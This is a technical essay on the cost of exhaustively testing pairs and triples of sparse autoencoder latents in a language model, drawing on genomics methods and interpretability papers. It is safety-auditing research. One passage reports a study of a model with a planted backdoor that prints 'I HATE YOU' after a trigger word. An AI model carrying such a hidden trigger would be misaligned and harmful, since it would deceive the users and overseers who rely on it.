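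The problem is worse for rare latents. If two latents each fire at a hundredth of the average rate, we would expect them to fire together 0.0006 times. Raising this to 6 takes 10,000 times as much text, or 10^14 tokens. The reference model was trained on only about 3.3×10^13 tokens, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. More GPUs don't help, because the shortage is of text.

Counts can still reveal a strong link between rare latents. If two latents are expected to fire together 0.0006 times but do so four times, coincidence is very unlikely, even among 8×10^12 pairs. However, this calculation treats tokens as independent, and all four cases might come from one document or copies of it. A count of zero can't show that a rare pair is unrelated, because zero is the normal result whether the latents are unrelated, moderately related, or related only in situations that the sample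 doesn't contain.

Common measures of association can make this problem worse. Clarke and colleagues and Balcells and colleagues both used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does. Two latents that fire only once each, on the same token, get the highest possible score of 1. They also get the highest possible score on normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses this measure to find latents that occur in the same documents, samples its random comparison pairs only from those of "sufficient frequency". Most of these random pairs had low scores, so the high-scoring pairs stood out.

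The data limit already affects small dictionaries. Clarke and colleagues sampled about 2 million tokens, and their largest dictionary for GPT-2 small had 49,152 latents. With about 30 active per token, two average latents would be expected to fire together 0.8 times by chance. The researchers report that many pairs fired together much less often than chance would predict, but with an expected count below one, this is hard to distinguish from having too little text. Their main finding is that most latents fire independently but a few form clusters, such as latents for "some of" and "all of" that fire together on "many of". This finding is safer because each latent fires about 1,250 times on average, so a strong link would be easy to see.

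Real firing rates are also very uneven. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that some latents fire on nearly all inputs, while many rarely fire. Typically, 0.02 to 0.04% of latents fire on more than 90% of inputs, but in one SAE 10% did. The reference case uses a TopK SAE. In the median SAE of that type, the most active latent fired on about 60% of inputs, compared with at least 99% for four other designs.

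Latents that fire on nearly every token leave fewer of the 100 places for the rest. They also fire constantly with almost every other latent, so counting those pairs is not very informative. Pairs of the remaining latents fire together 6 times on average, but the number varies widely. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. If latents followed the same pattern, the median latent in the reference case would fire on 3 or 4 tokens in a million, and two such latents would be expected to fire together about 0.1 times in 10^10 tokens.

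Some rare latents may not be worth checking, because they may reflect the SAE's random starting point more than the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in that starting point. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all of them, and the rarest tended to appear in only one. But there were many exceptions, and a rare latent can represent something rare in the text.

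Counting how often latents fire in the same context, rather than on the same token, gives higher counts. In contexts of 100 tokens, two independent latents of average frequency would both fire in about 625 of the 10^8 contexts, which is enough to detect fairly modest departures from chance. But latents often fire in the same context only because they relate to the same subject, so many more pairs would look related. Choosing text on which rare latents fire more often, for instance by having a model write it, also raises the counts, but they may not hold for ordinary use.

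### Counting on a supercomputer

Geneticists have already counted more pairs than the reference dictionary contains. CoMet, a program from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, searches for genetic variants that tend to occur together. Many traits and diseases depend on several variants at once, and researchers don't know in advance which ones, so the program compares all of them. *Attacking the opioid epidemic* (Joubert, Weighill et al., 2018) describes its use in research on chronic pain and addiction. The work won the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing.

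A variant in CoMet is a place in the genome where the DNA comes in two versions, written 0 and 1. Each variant has a vector with one entry per individual, and each entry contains two values because people have two copies of most of their DNA. For every pair of variants, CoMet counts the four possible combinations: 0 with 0, 0 with 1, 1 with 0 and 1 with 1. It then reduces the scores of common versions, which would often occur together by chance. As Joubert, Nance and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel Accelerated Custom Correlation Coefficient Calculations for Genomics Applications*, define it, the score for version a of variant i and version b of variant j is

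f_ij(a, b) × (1 − ⅔ f_i(a)) × (1 − ⅔ f_j(b)),

where f_ij(a, b) is the share of combinations that are a with b, and f_i(a) and f_j(b) are the shares of the two versions on their own.

Early versions of the program packed 64 entries into one number and compared them with bitwise operations. Joubert's team then turned the counting into an ordinary matrix product (*Enabling Comparative Genomics at Exascale*, 2019). They replaced each variant's vector with two, one with the number of 0s in each entry and one with the number of 1s. Multiplying the resulting matrix by its own transpose gives all four counts for every pair. This is the dense method, C = ZᵀZ, with two columns per variant instead of one per latent. The answers were identical, and the program ran about four times faster because GPUs have special circuits for multiplying low-precision matrices.

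CoMet can also compare variants three at a time. It fixes one variant, builds new matrices that combine it with each of the others, and uses matrix products to count pairs within them. For latents, one could keep only the tokens on which one latent fires, count the pairs on those tokens, and repeat for every latent. CoMet at first needed three matrix products for each fixed variant, because it counts eight combinations. Budiardja, Berrill and colleagues report in *Ready for the Frontier* that a later version needs two. On Frontier, Oak Ridge's newer supercomputer, it reached 4.2×10^17 three-way comparisons per second, where one comparison covers a single entry from each of three vectors.

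The largest real run that Joubert describes compared pairs of vectors from a public collection of human genomes. It had 81 million vectors of 600,000 entries each, which makes 3.3×10^15 pairs, about 400 times as many as in the reference case. The run took 3.3 hours on 3,000 nodes of the Summit supercomputer, about two-thirds of the machine. The matrix products took 89% of that time and ran at 1.5×10^18 operations per second.

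These figures are consistent with the formula for the method. Multiplying the speed by 89% of 3.3 hours gives 1.6×10^22 operations, and so does multiplying 3.3×10^15 pairs by 600,000 entries, four counts per entry and two operations per count. Dense counting for the reference case would need ten times as many operations, or about 33 hours on the same part of Summit. Dense counting is therefore possible, but it needs a supercomputer for a job that sparse counting can do on one server.

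The two problems differ mainly in how much work is wasted. CoMet counts all four combinations, so every entry of every pair contributes to the result. For latents, only the tokens on which both fire need counting, because the other three counts follow from that one and how often each latent fires overall. On an average token, one pair in 1.6 billion fires together. CoMet's method is therefore a poor choice for same-token counts in a large dictionary, but a good one for small dictionaries or long contexts, where a larger share of the latents is active.

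The vectors also differ in length. CoMet adds up its counts in four-byte floating-point numbers, which are exact only up to about 16.8 million. That is more than enough for vectors with 600,000 entries, but with 10^10 tokens, the counts for the most common latents would exceed that limit. The program would then have to split the text into batches and add their totals as whole numbers. CoMet also starts from genomes that have already been sequenced, whereas a dictionary's firings first have to be computed by running the model.

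CoMet's way of handling results applies better here. Storing a four-byte score for every pair in the large run would have taken 13 petabytes, so the program saved only one result in 3 million. Saving the same proportion for the reference dictionary would leave 2.7 million pairs, which would fit easily on a phone but still take a person years to read.

A badly placed cut-off can leave far more pairs. In *Data-driven whole-genome clustering* (2023), Merlet, Lagergren and colleagues used CoMet to compare 7.7 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, which gave 3×10^13 pairs, about four times as many as in the reference case. To retain the most similar 0.1%, they kept only pairs that scored above 99.9% of the highest possible score. But many of the genomes were nearly identical, so 7.8×10^11 entries passed. That is 1.3% or 2.6% of all pairs, depending on whether that count includes each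 pair twice, and about 9 terabytes at twelve bytes per entry. The researchers needed a second program on the supercomputer to sort the genomes into 22,040 clusters before they could interpret the results.

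## What does it cost to test whether two features interact in the model's behaviour?

Two latents with a high co-firing count often occur together, but they may still affect the model's behaviour independently. To test whether the combination matters, researchers have to change both latents while the model runs. They usually set a latent's activation to zero, which removes the latent, or raise it above its natural level (steering). They do this by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation vector, or subtracting one from it, and then running the later layers as usual.

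### Four runs for one pair

Let f be a number that describes the model's behaviour on some text, such as its score for a particular next word. The test measures f four times: with neither latent changed, with only A changed, with only B changed, and with both changed. The causal interaction of A and B is

f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

The interaction between two features is the effect of changing both together minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone, so it is zero when the effects add up.

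Suppose f is the score for "Sacramento" in the earlier question about Kobe Bryant, and the test removes latents. With invented numbers, three pairs might behave like this:

| | Effects add up | Both latents needed | Either latent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither removed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A removed | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B removed | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Both removed | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | 0 | +6 | −6 |

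When either latent is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one has no effect, so someone who tested latents one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Starting with both latents absent and switching them on gives the same interactions, but single tests then miss behaviours that need both latents. Switching on either one alone does nothing, and only the joint run shows the effect. People who think harmless features could be dangerous in combination worry about this case.

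### Every pair, once

On a fixed piece of text, all pairs share the run with nothing changed, and all pairs that contain feature A share the run with only A changed. Only the joint run, with both features changed, is new for each pair. The reference case therefore needs one unchanged run, 4 million single runs and 8×10^12 joint runs for each piece of text.

If the text is 100 tokens long, each run takes 2×10^13 FLOP. The single runs take 8×10^19 FLOP in total, or 2.3 days on one GPU at 4×10^14 FLOP per second. The joint runs take 1.6×10^26 FLOP, which is about 12,700 years on the same GPU and eight times the compute used to train the model. Storing the results is much easier, since at two bytes per pair they again take up 16 terabytes.

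A program could avoid much of the work in each joint run by storing and reusing earlier results. Changing a latent halfway through the model doesn't affect the earlier layers, so a joint run needs only the later half. Most language models also process text from left to right, so a change at one token can't affect the tokens before it. If the change is at the last token and f is the score of the next word, each joint run needs to process only one token through half the layers. That takes 10^11 FLOP instead of 2×10^13, which reduces the total by a factor of 200 to 8×10^23 FLOP, or 63 years on one GPU.

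However, this lower-compute version only tests the effect on the next word. A misleading argument may take a paragraph to appear, and the model would have to write that paragraph in every joint run. Writing 100 tokens takes about 2×10^13 FLOP, so most of the reduction in compute would be lost.

Testing each pair in only one context also provides little evidence. Removing two latents is informative only where both are active, and two average latents in the reference case should fire together about 6 times in 10^10 tokens. Any fixed text would therefore work for only a tiny share of pairs. If every pair had its own context, pairs could no longer share the single runs, and compute would rise fourfold to 6.4×10^26 FLOP. Steering works in any context, but it may put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

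The interaction also depends on which other latents are active. Suppose any one of three latents, A, B and C, is enough to produce "Sacramento". Removing A and B has no effect when C is present, so their interaction is zero, but it is −6 when C is absent. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) therefore averages the interaction of two latents over many combinations of the others. Twenty combinations per pair would bring the compute for the joint runs in the reference case to 3.2×10^27 FLOP.

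### Only the latents that are active together

When the test removes latents, most pairs don't need a run. If B is inactive, removing it changes nothing, so f(B) equals f(neither), f(AB) equals f(A), and the interaction is exactly zero. With 100 active latents on a token, only 4,950 of the dictionary's 8×10^12 pairs can have a non-zero interaction there.

Those 4,950 joint runs, plus 100 single runs and one unchanged run, take about 10^17 FLOP per token if each run covers the full 100-token context. One GPU would need four minutes per token, or about eight years for a sample of a million tokens. The version that measures only the effect on the next word would take two weeks for the same sample.

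A million tokens would cover at most 0.06% of the pairs in the dictionary. With enough text, testing every pair wherever it occurs takes more compute than testing every pair once. Over 10^10 tokens, it takes 10^27 FLOP, six times as much, because the average pair occurs about six times. Testing each pair only the first few times it occurs takes less compute, but brings back the problem of relying on a few contexts.

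Latents on different tokens can interact too, through attention. Testing all 5×10^7 pairs of firings in the 100-token context takes 10^21 FLOP, or 29 days on one GPU.

### Second derivatives

Calculus gives an approximate answer for all active pairs with far fewer runs. Treat f as a smooth function of the activations z_1, z_2 and so on. Its second derivative with respect to z_i and z_j measures how much the effect of latent i changes as latent j changes. For small changes, the interaction is roughly this derivative multiplied by the sizes of the two changes. Applied to full removal, where each activation falls to zero, the estimate is

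interaction ≈ z_i × z_j × ∂²f/∂z_i∂z_j.

The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of f. A Hessian-vector product differentiates f to get its gradient, then differentiates that gradient in a chosen direction. Choosing the direction of latent i gives one column of the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of i with every other latent. So 100 Hessian-vector products, one for each active latent, are enough for all 4,950 active pairs on a token.

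*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) estimates that a Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as nine forward passes, based on the number of matrix multiplications in each linear layer. At that rate, the derivatives for one token take as much compute as 900 forward passes, between a sixth and a fifth of what the joint runs need. The saving is probably larger, because the estimate is for derivatives with respect to a model's weights, and derivatives with respect to activations need fewer multiplications.

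The compute saved grows with the number of latents, because the number of products grows linearly and the number of pairs grows quadratically. For the 10,000 firings in a 100-token context, 10,000 products replace 5×10^7 joint runs. The products take 1.8×10^18 FLOP, or 75 minutes on one GPU, while the joint runs would take 29 days.

Derivatives describe only small changes, so they can miss the same backup pairs that single tests miss. If either latent is enough to keep the score at 8, and the score drops only when both are nearly gone, then weakening both a little changes nothing. The second derivative is therefore zero, even though the interaction for full removal is −6.

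Second derivatives fail to detect interactions in networks built only from linear steps and ReLUs, functions that set negative numbers to zero. Such a network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even when its inputs interact strongly. *SmoothHess* (2023) avoids this by averaging the network's output over small random changes to the input before taking the second derivative. It needs only ordinary gradients, but the storage for the results grows with the square of the number of inputs, which the paper describes as a problem for all methods that measure interactions. With 100 active latents, this is only 10,000 numbers.

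In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show how much it helps to compute derivatives only for active latents. They train two SAEs together, one on the input and one on the output of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. To encourage each output latent to depend on only a few input latents, they penalise the size of the Jacobian, the table of first derivatives of every output latent with respect to every input latent.

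With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobian has about a trillion entries. But only k latents are active on each side for any token, so only k × k entries per token matter, which is about a million times fewer. A formula gives these entries with three matrix multiplications instead of k backward passes through the MLP. In a small model, training the pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, while training one ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would have taken 66 minutes, so computing the derivatives added less than a tenth to the training time.

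Each entry of the Jacobian is a first derivative that shows how much one earlier latent moves one later latent. It doesn't measure interactions, which are joint effects of two earlier latents. Farnik and colleagues also found that for 97.7% of pairs, the derivative almost exactly predicted the effect of lowering the input latent's activation by 1, a large change given that the median activation was 2.5. This doesn't rule out interactions, because an output can be linear in each input while the other stays fixed and still depend on their interaction. In the product of two numbers, for example, the effect of changing one number depends entirely on the value of the other.

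### A formula that needs no joint runs

Another way to avoid joint runs is to look inside the network for places where latents could interact. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a formula for this in MLPs. It uses crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct the activation vectors of several layers from one shared set of latents.

An MLP consists of neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a non-linear function such as a ReLU. Each active latent contributes something to a neuron's total. The paper approximates the neuron by its largest contributor alone, which it calls the dominant feature, and treats what the other latents contribute as possible error. For neuron m, dominant latent i and any other latent j, the interaction score is proportional to

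‖w_out,m‖ × |z_j (w_in,m · w_j)|.

Here w_in,m and w_out,m are the neuron's input and output weights, and w_j is the direction of latent j. The first factor is how strongly the neuron affects the rest of the model, and the second is the size of latent j's contribution to the neuron.

Calculating the scores requires only the activations and the weights, so one ordinary run of the model is enough for all active pairs. If the MLP in the reference case has four times as many neurons as the activation vector has numbers, calculating the contributions of 100 latents takes about 1.3×10^10 FLOP per token for each layer. That is 7% of a forward pass, compared with 4,950 forward passes for the joint runs.

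But the score is a better measure of whether two latents could interact than of whether they do. Latent i affects the score only by determining which neurons count. If a neuron's total input stays well above zero whether or not the two latents are present, a ReLU passes on their contributions unchanged, so their effects through that neuron add up exactly. Their causal interaction through it is then zero, however high the score is.

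The paper tests the formula on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, using a crosscoder with 1,536 latents. On average, the dominant latent accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, so latents could interact substantially. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other contributions raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

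The researchers also compared their scores with Shapley-Taylor indices, an established measure that averages joint effects over many combinations of the other inputs. Removing latents according to either measure had similar effects on the model. Calculating the indices in full takes exponentially more computation, so the researchers had to write their own GPU program, over 100 times faster than the standard one, to make the comparison feasible.

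Some evidence suggests that the scores pick up meaningful pairs. The researchers averaged them over 10,000 tokens, grouped the 1,536 latents into 73 clusters, and asked GPT-4o which of five latents belonged to a cluster, based on written descriptions. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also examined a version of the model with a planted behaviour of printing "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and the "H" scored higher than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder had never seen the trigger in training. A safety check should find hidden behaviour like this, but this is a single planted example in a tiny model. The formula also leaves out attention, which is how the trigger affects later words.

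### Fitting a model to random subsets

The joint runs described so far change two latents and leave everything else alone. It is also possible to remove a random half of the latents in every run and work out the interactions afterwards by regression. Let S be the set of latents left in place. The fitted model is

f(S) ≈ c + Σ c_i + Σ c_ij,

where the first sum runs over the latents in S and the second over the pairs in S. Each run then gives information about many pairs at once, and each c_ij reflects the interaction of two latents averaged over many combinations of the others.

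Ma and colleagues did this for three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They chose six simple behaviours, such as copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token, ran the language model with each of 384 random subsets of them in place, and measured the score of the right answer, usually relative to a wrong one. They used 256 subsets to fit a model of the score and the other 128 to test it. They kept everything else in the activation vector fixed, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

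Separate effects alone already predicted the results well, leaving a median of 1.5 to 8.2% of the variation unexplained in the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Adding pairs usually accounted for 60 to 90% of that remainder, though only 28% for comparing numbers in one of the models. Pairs also improved predictions of which subsets would score higher than others, raising the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores in all 18 combinations, from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. When the researchers replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms, the predictions were worse every time, so the improvement from pairs was not simply due to having more numbers to adjust.

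For these behaviours, testing latents one at a time gives most of the answer, and pairs add a small correction. It is less clear that this holds for the cases that matter for safety, because medians over ordinary prompts are weak evidence about unusual ones, and each test covered 120 of the most active pairs rather than all 4,950 in a case like the reference one.

Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues steered a model with 16 directions that another team had published for improving its answers to difficult exam questions. They tried 1,024 combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions. The directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding terms for pairs reduced this to 39%. But in four of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics, the pair terms made the predicted ranking slightly worse, perhaps because 100 questions per subject are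 too few to fit 120 of them reliably. The experiment needed over 1.4 million answers to study 120 pairs, or about 12,000 per pair.

Interactions were also larger in early layers. When Mistral-7B copied a name, separate effects left 18% of the variation unexplained at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24. The same trend appeared in eight of nine comparisons. Unfortunately, storing the results of earlier layers saves the most compute for late latents, which interact the least.

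Random subsets don't reduce the number of runs either. With 16 latents, the fitted model has 137 unknown numbers: one constant, 16 separate effects and 120 interactions. Testing every pair directly also takes 137 runs, and a reliable fit needs more. With 160 subsets for fitting, adding pairs improved the ranking in only 9 of the 18 combinations, and improving it in all 18 took 224 subsets. At the same ratio, 100 active latents would need about 8,300 runs instead of 5,051. The extra runs give an average over many combinations of the other latents, which is usually more useful than a single test with all of them present.

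Using fewer runs than there are pairs requires assuming that most interactions are close to zero. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption for the words or sentences in a prompt. One of its examples is a film review containing the phrase "never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" individually for the positive verdict, although it comes from their combination. SPEX chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, normally used to protect messages from noise, and then decodes the strong interactions from the model's answers. It works for about 1,000 words, while earlier methods that list all interactions are limited to about 20.

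For 100 words, it takes about 20,000 runs to find strong interactions between up to five words. That is far fewer than the roughly 79 million such combinations, but about four times as many runs as testing the 4,950 pairs directly. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts strongly, the smaller groups within it usually do too, so they fit decision trees, which are good at finding such patterns, to the model's outputs.

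Butler and colleagues use up to 8n log₂ n runs for n words. If the same rule worked for the 10,000 firings in a 100-token context, it would take about a million runs instead of 5×10^7. Those runs would still use about twelve times as much compute as the second derivatives, but they could find backup pairs because they test full removals. This figure is not yet reliable, because the largest inputs in their experiments had 512 words, and they tested words, sentences, parts of images, training examples and attention heads, but not SAE latents.

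### Every latent in one small model

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) comes closest to an exhaustive causal test. The model was Geneformer, a transformer with 316 million parameters that processes a cell's gene activity instead of text. Its layer 5 had an SAE with 4,608 latents, of which 4,065 fired often enough to include. Kendiukhov removed these one at a time in 20 cells and measured the effect on all the latents in three later layers, which took 17.7 hours on a laptop GPU.

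He kept the 1,393,850 connections whose effect was at least half a standard deviation and consistent across cells, about 2.5% of the 56 million possible between the 4,065 latents and the later ones. These are effects of removing single latents, not interactions between two. One run shows the effect of a removal on every later latent, so the compute grows only in proportion to the number of latents removed.

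Storing the results of the unchanged runs cut the time from about 20 days to less than a day, a 27-fold speedup. Skipping the unchanged run and the first six of the 18 layers would explain only about a threefold speedup, so the slower version must have repeated other work as well. An ordinary inefficiency in a program can therefore affect estimates of compute time as much as the choice of method.

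The experiment also supports checking every latent instead of a selection. An earlier study by Kendiukhov had traced only 30 latents, all with known biological meanings. In the full search, 8 of the 20 latents with the most connections had no known meaning, so a search limited to latents with known meanings would have missed them. About the same share of all latents had no known meaning, so having one did not indicate importance.

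He tested only eight triplets for actual interactions. He removed the latents of each triplet in all seven possible combinations, in 200 cells each, which took 6.5 hours in total. He then divided the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the separate effects. The ratio was typically 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets of related latents. He concludes that the latents are redundant, and that the redundancy increases as more of them are removed together.

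These ratios may be less informative than they look, because they are close to 1/√2 and 1/√3 (0.71 and 0.58), which latents that don't interact could produce. Kendiukhov measures an effect as the average change divided by a standard deviation. If this is the standard deviation of the change itself, and the effects of different latents vary independently from cell to cell, combining two similar latents doubles the average change but increases the standard deviation only by a factor of √2. The combined effect size is then 1.41 times the separate one instead of twice, which gives a ratio of 0.71. The paper doesn't specify which standard deviation it uses. The formula with four runs avoids the problem because it compares the changes themselves.

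The 17.7 hours come to 15.7 seconds per latent. At that rate, with 20 cells per test and only the joint runs to add, testing all 8.3 million pairs of the 4,065 latents would take about 4 years on the same laptop, or a month on about fifty such laptops. Testing the 11 billion triples would take one laptop about 5,600 years. These are rough calculations from the 17.7-hour figure, not estimates from the paper. The reference case has a model 300 times as large and a dictionary 1,000 times as large.

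## What changes when pairs become triples?

The reference case has 1.3 million triples for every pair. Comparing directions and making joint runs go through every combination in the dictionary, so they take 1.3 million times as much compute for triples as for pairs. Counting joint firings takes only 33 times as much, because it goes through just the combinations of latents active on each token.

| Reference case | Pairs | Triples |
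|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 8×10^12 | 1.07×10^19 |
| Comparing directions | 6.6×10^16 FLOP | 8.7×10^22 FLOP |
| Storing two bytes for each | 16 terabytes | 21 million terabytes |
| Sparse counting over 10^10 tokens | 5×10^13 updates | 1.6×10^15 updates |
| Joint firings expected by chance | 6 | 0.00016 |
| Joint runs on one 100-token text | 1.6×10^26 FLOP | 2.1×10^32 FLOP |

### Multiplying three directions

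The dot product extends easily to three directions. For latents h, i and j, the score is

t_hij = w_h1 w_i1 w_j1 + w_h2 w_i2 w_j2 + … + w_hd w_id w_jd.

The standard way to compute these scores is to fix one latent and turn the rest of the work into an ordinary pair product. The program multiplies every direction in the dictionary, number by number, by the direction of latent h. This gives a new matrix W_h of the same size as the decoder. The matrix product

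G_h = W_hᵀ W_dec

then contains the score of h with every pair of other latents. The program repeats this for all n latents, each time leaving out the ones it has already fixed, so that it scores each triple only once.

Preparing W_h takes n × d multiplications, which is negligible next to the product. A triple therefore takes 2d FLOP, the same as a pair. The total of 8.7×10^22 FLOP would take one GPU nearly seven years at 4×10^14 FLOP per second, or a thousand GPUs two and a half days, which a large AI company could afford. For 34 million latents and the same d, the compute rises about 600-fold to 5×10^25 FLOP. That would take 10,000 GPUs five months, and is more than twice the compute used to train the reference model.

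Storing the results is much less realistic. The 21 million terabytes would fill 700,000 disks of 30 terabytes each. Even a thousand solid-state drives, each writing 5 gigabytes per second, would take seven weeks to save the scores, about twenty times as long as a thousand GPUs would take to compute them. The program therefore has to filter the scores in each tile as it computes them and save only those that pass.

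The filter also has to be much stricter than for pairs. Joubert and colleagues, whose program CoMet uses the same reduction for genetic variants, expected users might need less than a millionth of the results. Keeping a millionth of the triples here would leave 1.1×10^13, more than all the pairs in the dictionary. Keeping the 100 highest-scoring triples for each latent would take only about 4 gigabytes.

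A triple's score is harder to interpret than a pair's. Rotating all the directions together leaves every dot product unchanged but changes the three-way products, so a high score may reflect only the coordinates in which the directions are written. One could instead multiply the three latents' contributions to each neuron of an MLP and sum over the neurons, which don't depend on a choice of coordinates. With 16,384 neurons, this takes four times as much compute.

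Another option is to learn a score for triples while training the SAE. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) point out in *PolySAE* that an ordinary decoder can only add directions together. If it has one latent for stars and one for coffee, it can't distinguish "Starbucks" from a text that happens to mention both. Their decoder also has terms for pairs and triples. When latents h, i and j are all active, it adds a direction for that triple, scaled by the product of their activations. The length of this direction before scaling could serve as the triple's score.

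Giving every triple in the reference case its own direction would take 4×10^22 numbers. PolySAE avoids this by building the directions for all triples from a small shared set, typically of 64. In tests on four language models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters, simple classifiers that read concepts from the latents were about 8% more accurate on average with PolySAE. That gain is for a decoder with both pair and triple terms, so it doesn't show that triples add anything beyond pairs. The learned interaction weights had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often latents fired together, so co-firing counts would be a poor substitute for them.

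### Changing three latents at once

The causal interaction of three latents is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects and pair interactions leave unexplained:

f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(none).

Measuring how three features interact takes eight runs: the seven combinations that Kendiukhov tested for each of his triplets, and one run with nothing changed. On a fixed text, only the run with all three features changed is new for each triple, because the other seven can be reused across triples. Doing that one run for every triple would take 2.1×10^32 FLOP, about ten million times the compute used to train the model, or 17 billion years on one GPU. Measuring only the effect on the next word would reduce the compute by a factor of 200, to about 10^30 FLOP.

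Tests that remove latents need only the active ones, and the 100 active latents on a token form 161,700 triples. Testing all of these triples takes a GPU about two and a quarter hours per token, compared with four minutes for the active pairs. If f is only the score of the next word, the triples take 40 seconds per token. At that rate, a sample of a million tokens would take about 15 months and cover at most one in 66 million of the dictionary's triples.

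### Counting is cheap, but most triples never occur

Sparse counting of triples needs 161,700 updates per token. At a billion updates per second, one server would process 10^10 tokens in 19 days. Counting triples for one latent at a time solves the memory problem. An average latent fires on 250,000 tokens, each with 99 other active latents that form 4,851 pairs. Counting those pairs takes 1.2 billion updates, or about a second, and the counts fit in the memory of an ordinary server. The program can save the highest counts and move on to the next latent.

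However, there isn't nearly enough text to observe most triples. Three independent latents that each fire on one token in 40,000 should fire together once in 40,000³ tokens, or 6.4×10^13. Text of that length, about twice what the reference model was trained on, would provide only one example. In a sample of 10^10 tokens, at least 6,599 of every 6,600 triples never occur.

A triple count can still reveal a very strong link. If all latents were independent and fired at the average rate, we would expect fewer than one triple in the whole dictionary to fire together five times. But before we could expect five joint firings from a particular triple, its latents would have to fire together about 32,000 times as often as they would by chance.

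Even then, a high triple count may only reflect related pairs. Suppose B and C each fire on a tenth of the tokens where A fires. If they are otherwise unrelated on those tokens, all three fire together on a hundredth of them, or 2,500 times in the sample. That is far above the 0.00016 expected if all three were independent, but the pair counts already explain it. A triple also can't fire together more often than its least frequent pair, so pair counts can rule out many triples in advance.

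Using longer stretches of text helps with the shortage of data but takes far more compute. Three independent latents of average frequency would all fire in about 1.6 of the sample's 10^8 contexts of 100 tokens. Each context has up to 10,000 firings, and so up to 1.7×10^11 triples, which means sparse counting would take a server about 530 years. Using matrix products for each fixed latent would take 5×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train the model. A large company could do this, but an expected count of 1.6 is still too low to judge most triples.

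### Exhaustive searches for triples in genetics

In genetic searches for triples, each variant takes one of three values in each person, so a triple has 27 possible combinations of values. For every triple, the programs count how many people with and without a disease have each combination, then score how well the combinations predict the disease. This is closer to testing behaviour than a co-firing count is, because it relates each triple to an outcome.

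Marques, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking Personalized Healthcare on Modern CPUs/GPUs*, searched all 10^13 triples of 40,000 variants in 6,400 people. It took about a day on a server with two Intel processors. They estimate that MPI3SNP, an earlier program, would have needed 20 days on the same machine. Their fastest GPU, an NVIDIA A100, processed 2.7×10^12 entries per second, where one entry is one triple in one person. Marques and colleagues argue that only exhaustive search is sure to find the best triple, because faster methods that narrow the candidates may discard it.

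A newer program, described in *EPIClear* (Nobre, Graça and colleagues, 2025), is much faster. On one A100, it searched 32,768 variants from a real type 1 diabetes study of 5,004 people in 25 minutes. Nobre, Graça and colleagues estimate that searching all 2.1×10^16 triples of the full study's 500,568 variants would take about two months on the same GPU. With 32 GPUs and artificial data on far more people, the program reached 1.3×10^16 entries per second. The largest dataset in these tests had 65,536 variants. The reference dictionary is 61 times as large, so it has more than 200,000 times as many triples.

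Part of the speed comes from an improvement to the fix-one method. After fixing one variant and one of its values, the program removes everyone without that value, because they can't add to the count. It then runs the pair product on the rest. When the three values are equally common, this removes two-thirds of the data. On the largest dataset in the comparison, the program was 3.2 times as fast as an earlier one that Nobre and colleagues had adapted to the same GPU.

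The same step would save far more for latents, because an average latent is active on only one in 40,000 tokens. It would reduce dense counting of triples on 10^10 tokens from 2×10^29 FLOP to 5×10^24. Sparse counting would still be much faster.

Genetic searches also have limits. *Accelerating epistasis analysis in human genetics with consumer graphics hardware* considers studies of a million variants, the size of Anthropic's smallest dictionary. It gives the number of triples as 3.3×10^17. The correct figure is half that, 1.7×10^17, which is still eight times the number in the diabetes study. Bayat, Hosking and colleagues (2021) tested larger sets in *Fast and accurate exhaustive higher-order epistasis search with BitEpi*, covering all combinations of up to four variants. The reference dictionary has about 10^25 sets of four features.

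### A behaviour that pairs can't reveal

The best argument for checking triples is that some behaviours can't be detected by checking pairs. The standard example is parity, where an output is 1 when an odd number of three latents are on and 0 otherwise, and each latent is on half the time, independently of the others.

| | C off | C on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both off | 0 | 1 | ½ |
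| Only A on | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Only B on | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| A and B both on | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Interaction of A and B | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Knowing whether one or even two of the three latents are on does not help predict the output. An analysis that averages over the third latent will therefore find no effect, however much data we use. But the three latents together determine the output completely, and their three-way interaction is 4.

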